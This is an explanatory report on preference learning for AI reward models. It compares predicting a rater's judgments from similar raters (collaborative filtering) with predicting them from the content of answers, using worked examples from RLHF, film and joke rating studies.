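# Predicting Rater Preferences from Rater Similarity in Preference Learning

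## What is predicted when a reward model learns from many raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments. Developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the AI system to write answers that score highly. The method is useful when nobody can write a rule in advance for what makes an answer good.

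Raters, the people who judge the answers, often disagree. The usual reward model still gives each answer a single score, and it is not obvious whose opinion that score predicts. Designers of recommender systems for films and news face a similar problem. They have long predicted what a person will think of an item either by studying the item itself or by finding people who have agreed with that person before. The usual reward model takes the first approach and bases its prediction on the answer itself.

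### From a rater's screen to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The resulting models are called InstructGPT, and the procedure used to train them became standard.

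Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. The training data for this comparison includes the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer, but not the rater's reason, which could have been the correct name, the fuller reply or the note of caution.

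Rating interfaces differ between projects. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers at once, and each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Other early projects asked raters to mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that the developers still reduced these ratings to a binary signal before fitting the reward model. He also points out that the "chosen" answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

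To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer, and trained it to output one number for a prompt and an answer. They then used its scores to train the AI system itself. The system receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system from drifting too far from the model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the scores came from the reward model instead of the raters.

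### A formula with no symbol for the rater

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

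Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)) and adjusts the model to lower the total. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Direct preference optimization, a later method, trains the AI system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it usually uses the same formula.

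The score in the formula depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the rater, which means, as Liu and colleagues put it, that all raters are assumed to share one preference mechanism. Suppose that 100 raters make the same comparison and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 1. Two different groups could have produced that count. In one, every rater leans mildly towards A and would choose it 73 times in 100 if asked repeatedly. In the other, 73 raters always choose A and 27 always choose B. The fitted gap is the same for both, but the formula describes only the first group, where all raters share the same scores and their choices differ only by chance. To tell the groups apart, a developer would have to give the same people the same comparison twice, or keep track of who chose what across many comparisons.

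Christiano and colleagues also accounted for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however large the gap between two clips. This is a reasonable way to allow for accidental responses, but it treats the considered judgment of a rater with different preferences as an error.

Disagreement is common enough for this to matter. The InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6% of the time. (The similarity to the 73% above is a coincidence. Two raters who each choose A with a probability of 73% would agree only about 61% of the time.) To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one judgment for most comparisons, and they acknowledged that several judgments on each would have helped show where raters differ.

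Some researchers give each rater a reliability number, β, and write the probability as σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). A β near zero describes a rater who chooses almost at random. But β cannot describe someone who prefers short answers where others prefer long ones, because the higher-scoring answer remains the more likely choice for every positive β. A fuller fix is to make the score depend on the person. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) writes the score as f(u, r), where u is the user and r is now the response, and describes the universal model as the case that ignores u. According to *PEBS* (2026), such a model, trained on pooled ratings, fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual.

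In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question for the field. Before any data are examined, the formula assumes that disagreement is noise.

### Two ways to fill an empty cell

Putting the rater back turns the data into a table. Each row is a rater, each column is an item, and each cell holds a judgment or nothing. In this invented example the items are comparisons between an answer A and an answer B:

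| Rater | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Comparison 4 | Comparison 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | A | ? | – |
| Ben | A | B | A | B | – |
| Chloe | B | A | – | A | – |
| Dev | B | – | B | A | – |

One way to predict Ana's choice in comparison 4 is to read the answers. If she chose the shorter answer in all three earlier comparisons, and A is the shorter one here, the prediction is A. Length is a content feature, which is a feature that a program can compute from the prompt and the answer. Modern reward models use far richer content features. They start from the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B), and in the simplest version the score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

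The other way is to ignore the text and use the other raters' rows. Ben has agreed with Ana three times out of three, and he chose B. Chloe and Dev have disagreed with her every time, and they chose A. Both facts suggest that Ana will choose B. This method is called collaborative filtering, and there are several formulas for the next step, which is turning agreement into a numerical weight for each rater. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, used it to predict which articles readers of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, would like. They described the task as filling in the missing cells of a matrix, using the heuristic that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) applies the same approach to content moderation, with moderators in place of users and judgments of severity in place of ratings.

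In the example, Ana's own habits and her neighbour's choice support opposite predictions, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them. Resnick and colleagues preferred human neighbours because computers in 1994 handled synonyms and context poorly, and because people could judge qualities such as authoritativeness that a word filter missed. Language models have largely removed the first reason. Experiments are needed to determine how much the second still matters.

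*Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (Schein, Popescul and colleagues, 2002) defines pure collaborative filtering as ignoring the attributes of items, and pure content-based filtering as ignoring the data of other users. A pooled reward model, one fitted to all raters' judgments together, fits neither definition, because it uses the text and learns from everybody's choices. But it ignores who made each choice, which is the left-hand column of the table. On comparison 4 it would lean towards A, which two of the three people who answered chose, and it would predict the same for Ana and Dev.

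Real tables are mostly empty. Schein and colleagues worked with film ratings from 943 people on 1,682 films. For the 331 films they set aside for testing, people had filled 19,192 of 312,133 possible cells, or about 6%. That can still be enough for collaborative filtering. The rest of the data held an average of 85 ratings per person on 1,351 films, so two people would have about five films in common even if they picked at random. The InstructGPT data were harder to use this way. Where only one of about 40 raters judges each comparison, 2.5% of the cells are full and no two raters have any of those comparisons in common. Ben's judgments could not help predict Ana's, because there would be no way to see whether the two agree.

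Nobody has judged comparison 5, so there are no other raters' judgments to predict from, even if we know how well the raters agreed in the past. GroupLens likewise made no prediction for an article that nobody had read. This is the cold-start problem, and Schein and colleagues note that it also arises for new people, who have no past ratings to compare with anyone's. Information about an item's content can help. Schein and colleagues' system represented each film by its cast, so it could use ratings of older films to make predictions about a new release with actors from those films.

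Cold start affects new releases and new customers on a film service, but it is the normal condition for a reward model. During PPO, the AI system writes new answers, and the reward model has to score each one even though no rater has seen it. Liu and colleagues identify this as the difference from ordinary ranking problems, which usually compare a fixed set of items. Collaborative filtering alone therefore cannot do a reward model's job, even if it predicts raters better on the answers they have judged. Any method that uses rater similarity must also process the text of the answers. Most people who later use the AI system are new too, so they have no row in the table unless someone asks them for judgments.

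### Three targets

So far, "prediction" has meant filling in Ana's cell with what she would say. This is one of three targets, and doing well on one does not mean doing well on the others.

Suppose that in comparison 4 the shorter answer, A, gets a date wrong, and the instructions to raters put accuracy first. Chloe chose A, so a model of her judgment should output A. The average judgment also favours A, by two to one. But the intended values, the standard that the people who set the task want the AI system to learn, favour B. A predictor that outputs A is right about both Chloe and the average, but it trains the system to prefer the answer with the mistake. Ben's choice of B matches the intended values, but the table doesn't show whether he noticed the date or preferred B for another reason, such as its tone.

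Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT follows the preferences of its raters, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and also those of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. These two sets of preferences were not independent, since the researchers had chosen raters partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. Ouyang and colleagues added that the average preference may be the wrong target when raters disagree, and that if a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of raters from that group might deserve more weight. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as the central statistical problem, ahead of the choice of model.

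Written instructions do not settle what the intended values are either. The InstructGPT researchers prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, but in the final evaluations they asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which were what they really cared about. A reward model that predicted every training judgment perfectly would still have learned a standard that the researchers did not fully hold. Whether raters follow the instructions or their own values is another open question, according to Lambert.

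It is not yet clear whether the judgments of people who have agreed with a rater before predict that rater's next judgment better than the content does, first for films and jokes and then for AI answers. It is also unclear whether any advantage holds when the answer is new, and how a developer should use that knowledge when pooling, weighting or clustering raters. Raters may agree because they share a taste that departs from the intended values.

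## How is similarity between raters measured and turned into a prediction?

Collaborative filtering has to measure how alike two raters are and turn other raters' judgments into a prediction. The neighbour method, which Resnick and colleagues used in GroupLens, does both with simple arithmetic. Much of the later work either refines this method or is meant to avoid its main requirement, that both raters have judged some of the same items.

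### Ana, Ben and Cal

Suppose three people rate items from 1 to 5, and we want to predict Ana's rating of item 5.

| Rater | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cal | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The plain average of the two known ratings of item 5 is 3. The neighbour method starts by subtracting each rater's mean from their ratings, because some people score everything higher than others do. Ana, Ben and Cal each average 3 over the first four items, so Ana's deviations are +2, −2, +1 and −1, Ben's are +1, −1, +2 and −2, and Cal's are −2, +2, −1 and +1.

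Next comes the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 (perfect opposites) to +1 (perfect agreement):

w = Σ(Ana's deviation × other's deviation) / √(Σ(Ana's deviation)² × Σ(other's deviation)²)

The sums cover only the items that both people rated. For Ana and Ben, the numerator is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each person's squared deviations add up to 10, so the denominator is √(10 × 10) = 10 and the correlation is 0.8. For Ana and Cal, the numerator is −10, so the correlation is −1.0.

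The prediction is Ana's mean plus a weighted average of the others' deviations on item 5, with the correlations as weights. Ben's rating of 5 is 2 above his mean, and Cal's rating of 1 is 2 below his:

3 + (0.8 × 2 + (−1.0) × (−2)) / (0.8 + 1.0) = 3 + (1.6 + 2) / 1.8 = 5

Cal's rating is as useful here as Ben's. Cal dislikes what Ana likes, so his low rating of item 5 is evidence that she will like it, and it would give a prediction of 5 even without Ben's rating. Resnick and colleagues describe a practical case in which a reader wrongly thinks that 1 is the best score. Her ratings correlate negatively with those of like-minded readers, so the formula reverses her ratings.

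The denominator must sum the absolute values of the weights, as it does in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (Breese, Heckerman and Kadie, 1998). *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2002) prints a plain sum instead. The two sums are equal when no weight is negative, and many of the 2002 paper's runs set negative correlations to zero, but with Cal included the plain sum would predict −15 for Ana. The prediction also depends on which ratings are used to calculate each person's mean. Breese and colleagues average everything a person has rated, including item 5, which raises Ben's mean to 3.4, lowers Cal's to 2.6 and brings the prediction down to 4.6.

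The weights also don't indicate how reliable the prediction is. If Ben were the only neighbour, the prediction would be 5 whether his correlation with Ana was 0.8 or 0.1, because his weight would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

Real raters may not have opposites as reliable as Cal. In *Collaborative Filtering by Personality Diagnosis*, Pennock, Horvitz and colleagues (2000) proposed a method that doesn't use opposites. It treats Ana as a noisy copy of one of the other raters and calculates the probability of each candidate from how close their ratings are to hers. With the noise level they chose for film ratings, and only Ben and Cal as candidates, Ben would get about 95% of the probability and Cal about 5%. Cal's rating would then pull the prediction slightly towards 1. This method still predicted film ratings better than correlation did. The two methods also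 differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that opposites are useless, only that a method can predict well without them.

### Which parts of the method matter

Herlocker and colleagues varied the neighbour method one part at a time, using 100,000 ratings from 943 users of the film site MovieLens. They hid ten ratings from each test user and measured the average error in stars. Predicting a film's average rating for every user gave an error of 0.835. Taking the user's own mean and adding the average deviation of the film's raters from their own means, without using similarity, cut the error to 0.784. Weighting up to 60 neighbours by similarity cut it to 0.751. About three fifths of the improvement therefore came from allowing for generous and harsh raters, and the rest from finding similar ones.

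When raters compare two AI answers, there is no gain from adjusting for how generous or harsh each rater is, because both kinds of rater must pick one of the two. Any gain from collaborative filtering therefore has to come from similarity between raters.

Keeping only the closest neighbours made the predictions worse. With 5 neighbours the error was 0.784, no better than with no similarity at all, and it levelled off at around 20 neighbours. Herlocker and colleagues also tried excluding everyone whose correlation with the user was below 0.5. They could then predict only 15% of the hidden ratings, and on those the error was 0.784, compared with 0.686 when they included the weaker neighbours. Even the best match among 943 people predicts a user's ratings imperfectly, and averaging over many imperfect matches removes some of their individual quirks.

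The early systematic comparison of whole algorithms was the 1998 study by Breese and colleagues. They used visits to areas of Microsoft's website, Nielsen records of television viewing, and ratings from a film site named EachMovie. They varied how much each algorithm knew about the person, from two ratings up to all but one. Besides correlation, they tested a cluster model, in which raters belong to a few hidden groups and a rating depends only on the group, and a Bayesian network, which predicts each item from a few related items. These are the average errors on EachMovie's scale of 0 to 5:

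| Ratings known for the person | Correlation | Cluster model | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.257 | 1.127 | 1.143 |
| 5 | 1.139 | 1.144 | 1.154 |
| 10 | 1.069 | 1.138 | 1.139 |
| All but one | 0.994 | 1.103 | 1.066 |

With two known ratings, placing a person in a broad group worked better than measuring their similarity to individuals, but with ten or more, individual similarity clearly worked better. Correlation and the Bayesian network were each best or statistically tied for best in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset, amount of information and scoring rule. Correlation also beat a list of the most popular items in all 12 tests that scored a ranked list.

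Such results depend on how carefully each method is set up. Vector similarity, an alternative to correlation, compares two people's ratings the way document search compares word counts. Breese and colleagues reported an error of 2.136 for vector similarity when all but one of a person's ratings were known. Pennock and colleagues repeated the test on the same subset of EachMovie and got an error of 1.000, nearly the same as for correlation. They could not explain why their result differed from the earlier one.

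### Agreement on comparisons

Each comparison is coded as +1 if the rater chose answer A and −1 if they chose B. The simplest measure of similarity between two raters is raw agreement, p, the share of their common comparisons on which they made the same choice. The product of their choices is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so the average product is 2p − 1, which can serve as the weight in the neighbour formula. Raters who always agree get a weight of +1, those who agree half the time get 0, and those who never agree get −1. In comparison 4 of the earlier table, the vote is two to one for A, but with these weights all three votes count towards B in the prediction for Ana.

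Raw agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two moderators each mark 10% of answers as harmful, completely at random. They will agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two moderators, κ is 0. When raters compare two answers, the order of the answers is usually arbitrary, so each rater chooses the first about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and κ reduces to 2p − 1, where p is the observed agreement rate. By this formula, the 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT raters gives a κ of about 0.45.

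But this correction does not allow for easy comparisons. Imagine 100 comparisons. In 60 of them one answer is so bad that everybody chooses the other. The remaining 40 are contested, and raters as a whole split evenly on each. Three pairs of raters might then look like this:

| How the pair behaves on the 40 contested comparisons | Raw agreement | κ with 50% chance agreement | Corrected for each comparison |
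|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agree half the time | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Never agree | 60% | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The middle pair share only the ability to recognise a bad answer, yet their κ is a fairly high 0.6. The last pair disagree on every contested comparison, and their κ is still positive. The final column corrects this by calculating chance agreement separately for each comparison. If a share q of all raters choose A, two raters picked at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 1 for the easy comparisons and 0.5 for the contested ones. The average, 0.8, replaces 0.5 in the formula for κ. To estimate q, though, a developer needs several judgments on every comparison.

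Designers of film recommenders noticed the same problem. Herlocker and colleagues point out that most MovieLens users liked *Titanic*, so two people who both rate it highly may share little else, whereas *Sleepless in Seattle* separates fans of romance from fans of action. They gave more weight to films with widely varying ratings, but were surprised to find no significant effect. They suggest one possible reason, which is that disliking a popular film reveals a lot about a person, and their scheme gave that opinion less weight too. Breese and colleagues had more success giving less weight to items that many people had rated, which cut the correlation method's error on EachMovie by an average of 6.5%. However, their weights depended on how many people had rated a film, not on how much those people agreed.

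Similarity can also vary by subject. Resnick and colleagues kept a separate table of ratings for each Usenet newsgroup because two people might agree about technical articles and disagree about jokes. Raters of AI answers could agree about code and disagree about poems. Splitting the data by subject would capture these differences but leave fewer shared items in each part.

### How much overlap is enough?

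Two raters who agree on 14 of 20 shared comparisons have an agreement rate of 70%. The usual approximation for the 95% interval around a proportion is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If two raters agree on 70% of 20 shared comparisons, the 95% interval for their true agreement rate is about 50% to 90%, so they may agree no more often than chance or be nearly interchangeable. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many shared comparisons. With 100 comparisons the interval is about 61% to 79%, and with 500 it is about 66% to 74%.

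Picking out the best matches makes the problem of chance agreement worse. If 1,000 raters chose at random, about 58 of them would agree with Ana on at least 14 of 20 comparisons. With only 5 shared comparisons, about 31 would agree with her on all of them. A developer who looked for Ana's nearest neighbours would find these raters first. The correlation of 0.8 between Ana and Ben could also be due to chance, since putting Ben's four scores in a random order would give a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six.

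Herlocker and colleagues found that users often had neighbours with very high correlations based on only three to five shared films, and that these neighbours were frequently terrible predictors. Even in the full MovieLens database of about 80,000 users, there were few exceptionally high correlations between people who shared more than 20 films. Their remedy was to set a cutoff of 50 shared films and multiply any correlation based on fewer by n/50, where n is the number of films shared. A correlation of 0.8 based on 4 films then counts as 0.064, well below a correlation of 0.4 based on 50. This improved accuracy, often by more than the choice of similarity measure did. A cutoff of 10 films increased the error, while cutoffs of 25 or more reduced it, and going beyond 50 made little further difference.

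### Similarity without shared items

Suppose Ben has rated some items in common with Ana and others in common with Eve, but Ana and Eve have no items in common. The neighbour method then has no weight for Eve when predicting Ana's ratings. Even if Ana resembles Ben and Ben resembles Eve, the correlations alone don't guarantee that Ana resembles Eve. If all three had rated the same items and both known correlations were 0.8, the third would have to be at least 0.28, but if both were 0.5, it could be as low as −0.5. When the pairs have rated different items, even these lower limits are not guaranteed.

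Matrix factorisation makes the inference possible by adding an assumption, which is that a few underlying dimensions account for most differences in taste. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write a predicted rating as:

rating = overall mean + item offset + rater offset + (rater vector · item vector)

In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less. Before considering Joe's tastes, the prediction is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. The last term adjusts this prediction for his tastes. A rater vector is a short list of fitted numbers, typically 20 to 100, and each item has a list of the same length. The term is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The total is positive if Joe likes the qualities the film has and negative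 if he dislikes them.

No one specifies in advance what the dimensions mean. When Koren and colleagues fitted such a model to Netflix ratings, the first dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads, and the second from mainstream, formulaic films to quirky independent ones. Two raters with similar vectors get similar predictions on every item, even if they have never rated the same item. Cal, whose tastes are opposite to Ana's, gets a vector that points the other way, so his ratings still help to fit the dimensions that predict hers.

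To fit the model, a program looks for the offsets and vectors that minimise the sum of squared errors over the known ratings, plus a penalty on large values:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (squared sizes of the offsets and vectors)

Without the penalty, a vector of 50 numbers for a rater with only three ratings could match those three exactly and predict the rater's other ratings badly. Stochastic gradient descent, one way to find the minimum, goes through all the ratings many times and adjusts the numbers a little after each rating. Suppose each vector contains a single number, 0.5 for Joe and 0.4 for *Titanic*. The prediction is 3.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.1. If Joe actually gave the film 5 stars, the error is 0.9. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, Joe's number rises by 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.031, and the film's rises by 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.041. The other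 common method, alternating least squares, holds the rater vectors fixed while solving for the best item vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

A comparison between two answers depends on the difference between the rater's predicted scores for them. The overall mean and the rater's offset are the same for both answers, so they cancel out. This leaves the difference between the answers' offsets, which is the same for all raters, and a term that depends on the rater's vector. Applying the sigmoid function to the score difference gives a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's score can vary from rater to rater.

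Koren and colleagues conclude from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, that matrix factorisation is better than neighbour methods. Its advantage depends on the data. *Content-boosted Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2012) cites results on the Netflix ratings in which the typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.9174 stars for a neighbour method alone and 0.9167 for matrix factorisation alone. Combining them reduced it to 0.8982, which suggests that they pick up partly different patterns. In *A Comparative Study of Collaborative Filtering Algorithms* (2012), Lee, Sun and Lebanon ran 15 algorithms on subsets of the Netflix data. Matrix factorisation was generally the most accurate once there were more than about 3,000 raters, but with few raters it was hardly better than the simpler neighbour methods. When ratings were very sparse, using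 a person's or an item's average rating as the prediction worked remarkably well.

Comparisons between methods also depend on how well each one is tuned. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) showed in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that plain matrix factorisation, when carefully set up, beat the reported results of every newer method on a standard set of 10 million film ratings. For five years, researchers had been comparing their new methods with badly tuned versions of it. A claim that content predicts preferences better than rater similarity, or the reverse, is similarly suspect until both methods have been tuned with equal care.

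### When each comparison has one judge

When only one rater judges each comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, no two raters overlap. Matrix factorisation cannot fill this gap, because there is no Ben to connect Ana with Eve. Suppose a program fits vectors to such data and Ana's vector happens to match Ben's. Reversing the sign of every number in Ana's vector and in the vectors of the comparisons she judged leaves her predicted judgments unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The fit to other raters' judgments also stays the same, because nobody else judged those comparisons, and the penalty doesn't change because it depends only on squares. The model therefore fits equally well whether Ana's vector matches Ben's or is its opposite, so the data cannot show which is right.

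A developer can create overlap by giving some comparisons to several raters. If N judgments are spread evenly over m raters, with k raters on each comparison, two raters share on average N(k − 1) / (m(m − 1)) comparisons. For 10,000 judgments and 40 raters:

| Raters per comparison | Different comparisons covered | Average overlap between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 6 |
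| 5 | 2,000 | 26 |
| 40 | 250 | 250 |

More overlap means fewer prompts and answers for the reward model to learn from. The number of raters matters even more. If 1,000 raters supply the same 10,000 judgments, with five on each comparison, two raters share an average of only 0.04 comparisons, and most pairs share none. Pennock and colleagues had this problem with CiteSeer, a library of computer science papers where most users had documents in common with only one or two others. To test their method, they had to discard every document with fewer than 15 raters.

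Raters in a large pool who have no comparisons in common may still be linked through chains of comparisons shared with other raters, which graph-based collaborative filtering follows. If each comparison has only one judge, there are no such chains, and any link between raters has to come from information outside the table of judgments. That information could be a fact about the raters, such as their age, which Koren and colleagues show how to add to a rater vector. It could also be the text of the answers, which reward models with rater vectors use instead of fitting a separate vector for each item.

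## For films, jokes and other matters of taste, do similar raters predict better than content?

For films and jokes, other people's ratings have predicted a person's rating better than simple content features, such as a film's cast or a joke's length. But most of the advantage comes from averaging everyone's ratings. Similarity between raters adds less, and only for people who have already rated enough items. Content features have improved since researchers made these comparisons.

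To see what each source of information contributes, it helps to split a rating into parts, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, do for films:

rating = appeal of the film + generosity of the rater + personal match + noise

In matrix factorisation, the item offset estimates a film's appeal, the rater offset estimates the rater's generosity, and the vectors estimate the personal match between them. Noise includes things like the rater's mood and company that evening. Ratings from strangers are enough to estimate a film's appeal, so rater similarity is useful only for estimating the match.

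### Ten ratings of a new film

In *Recommending New Movies*, Pilászy and Tikk (2009) collected metadata, such as cast or genre, for the films in the Netflix Prize. They found that even ten ratings of a new film were more valuable than its metadata for predicting users' ratings.

For their content method, Pilászy and Tikk started with the vectors that matrix factorisation had fitted to the ratings, then looked for a linear transformation that would turn a film's metadata into numbers as close as possible to its fitted vector. Their methods could handle 140,000 features, provided that most were zero for any one film. A new film has metadata but no ratings, so the transformation supplies its vector. The method could therefore predict that Ana would like a new film and Cal would not. It also used other people's ratings, because the fitted vectors came from ratings of older films. Pilászy and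 Tikk report that its accuracy was comparable to that of collaborative filtering.

The ten ratings went into a much cruder model, described as a "simple baseline rating-based predictor". Researchers normally build such a baseline from averages, such as the film's mean rating adjusted for how generously the user rates, without measuring similarity between raters. If this one was typical, the ten ratings affected the prediction only through the film's average. The result would then show that metadata is a poor guide to a film's appeal, but not that similar raters predict better than content.

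Ten ratings give a fair estimate of a film's average rating. If ratings of a film have a standard deviation of 1 star, the mean of ten has a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32 stars. Metadata cannot distinguish a good film from a bad one with the same genre and actors.

A later result fits this reading. *Cold-start recommendations in Collective Matrix Factorization* (2018) reports that predictions for new users and new items were better than non-personalised ones, but worse than predictions for users and items with ratings. Predictions were more reliable for new users than for new items. One likely reason is that a service can use a film's existing ratings to estimate its appeal to a new user, but a new film has no ratings.

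### How much similarity adds

Jokes allow a cleaner test, because thousands of people have rated every item in one dataset. Jester is a website that asked visitors to rate 100 jokes from −10 to +10. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2015), in *You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn*, took 14,000 people who had rated all 100 and divided them at random into communities of 250. They set aside ten jokes and tried to predict, for every pair of those jokes, which one each person had rated higher. Each prediction could use only the ratings of the person's own community. These are the results when the simulated person had already rated about 90 jokes:

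| Basis of the prediction | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The person's own ratings of jokes that others rated similarly | 65% |
| Average of the ten most similar people | 64% |
| Average of everyone, weighted by similarity | 64% |
| Average of everyone with a positive correlation | 63% |
| Average of everyone | 62% |
| The single most similar person | 59% |
| Length of the joke | 57% |
| One person picked at random | 54% |

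Guessing would score 50%. Predicting from the ten most similar people scores 64%, and predicting from everyone's average, which ignores similarity, scores 62%. The top method in the table also ignores the text of the jokes. It finds jokes that people rated in a similar pattern to the target joke and predicts from the person's own ratings of them.

A joke's length was the only content feature in the test, and it predicted better than a random person's opinion and nearly as well as the most similar person's. Other people's ratings did better than length because there were 249 of them to average. A program that could understand the joke might do much better than one that only measured its length.

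Chen and colleagues compared several prediction methods on 551 film ratings by 277 MovieLens members, who had earlier told the site that they had not seen the films. When a member rated two films differently, the films' average ratings put them in the right order 61.5% of the time. Matrix factorisation was right 63.8% of the time, and a method based on the member's own ratings of similar films was right 66.9% of the time. Only 77 members had such pairs, and each figure is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so the personalised methods may not be more accurate than the average.

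Another measure from Chen and colleagues gives clearer evidence that collaborative filtering captures some of the personal match between member and film. They subtracted a prediction based on the member's and the film's average ratings from each rating, which left mainly the personal match and noise. What was left had a correlation of 0.39 with matrix factorisation's predictions and 0.41 with those of the similar-films method.

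Chen and colleagues also fitted a regression that combined these predictions with other information, including the film's genres and the member's familiarity with them. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the later ratings, compared with 0.56 for the similar-films method alone, but it ranked films no better. Genre seems to add little to collaborative filtering, although the regression was trained on only a few hundred ratings.

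### When the average is the better guide

A prediction can miss because it aims at the wrong target, which is bias, or because it rests on too few ratings, which is variance. For a squared error, the two add up:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Everyone's average rating is a biased prediction for any person whose taste differs from the crowd's, but it has almost no variance. Relying on a few similar people reduces the bias but increases the variance.

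Suppose that Ana's taste puts her half a star above the average opinion of a film, and that each person's rating has a variance of 1. Leaving out the noise in Ana's own rating, which no method can predict, the errors are:

| Raters in the average | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 people | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.254 |
| One person who shares Ana's taste | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten people who share Ana's taste | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
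| Ten people who only appear to share it | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Ten real matches predict much better than the crowd, but ten false ones predict worse. In a mixture, the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of real matches. Three real matches out of ten are enough to beat the crowd, since they lower the total to about 0.22, but two are not, since they lower it only to 0.26. Ana gains from similarity only if she has rated enough items to identify her real matches.

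By the same calculation, when a new film has only ten ratings, using similarity can improve only a little on a plain average. If three of the ten raters share Ana's taste and a program can identify them, averaging only their ratings gives an error of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.22 from averaging all ten. The best possible weighting of the ten would reduce the error to 0.18, but a real program would have to estimate the weights.

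The Jester simulation follows this pattern as a person rates more jokes. When a person had rated few jokes, the best method was to average the ratings of everyone whose ratings correlated positively with theirs, which needs only a rough idea of who is similar. Methods that relied more heavily on similarity did better than the average of everyone after about 15 jokes, and better than the average of the positively correlated group after about 25. The best number of similar people to consult fell from around 100 for people who had rated few jokes to around 30 for those who had rated many.

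GroupLens, the University of Minnesota laboratory that runs MovieLens, studied the same problem with film ratings. MovieLens had required new members to rate 15 films before it gave them personal recommendations, and the researchers wanted to know whether fewer would be enough. They hid most of some users' past ratings and tested how well three algorithms predicted them. On most measures, even the best algorithm needed two or three ratings from a user to predict better than a film's average rating. It needed at least four to beat that average adjusted for how generously the user rates films.

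The low figure of four does not apply to the neighbour method. In their slides on the study, Kluver and Konstan (2014), in *Evaluating Recommender Behavior For New Users*, give the number of ratings each algorithm needed to beat the baseline on accuracy:

| Algorithm | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4 |
| Similarity between users | 9 |
| Similarity between films | More than 19 |

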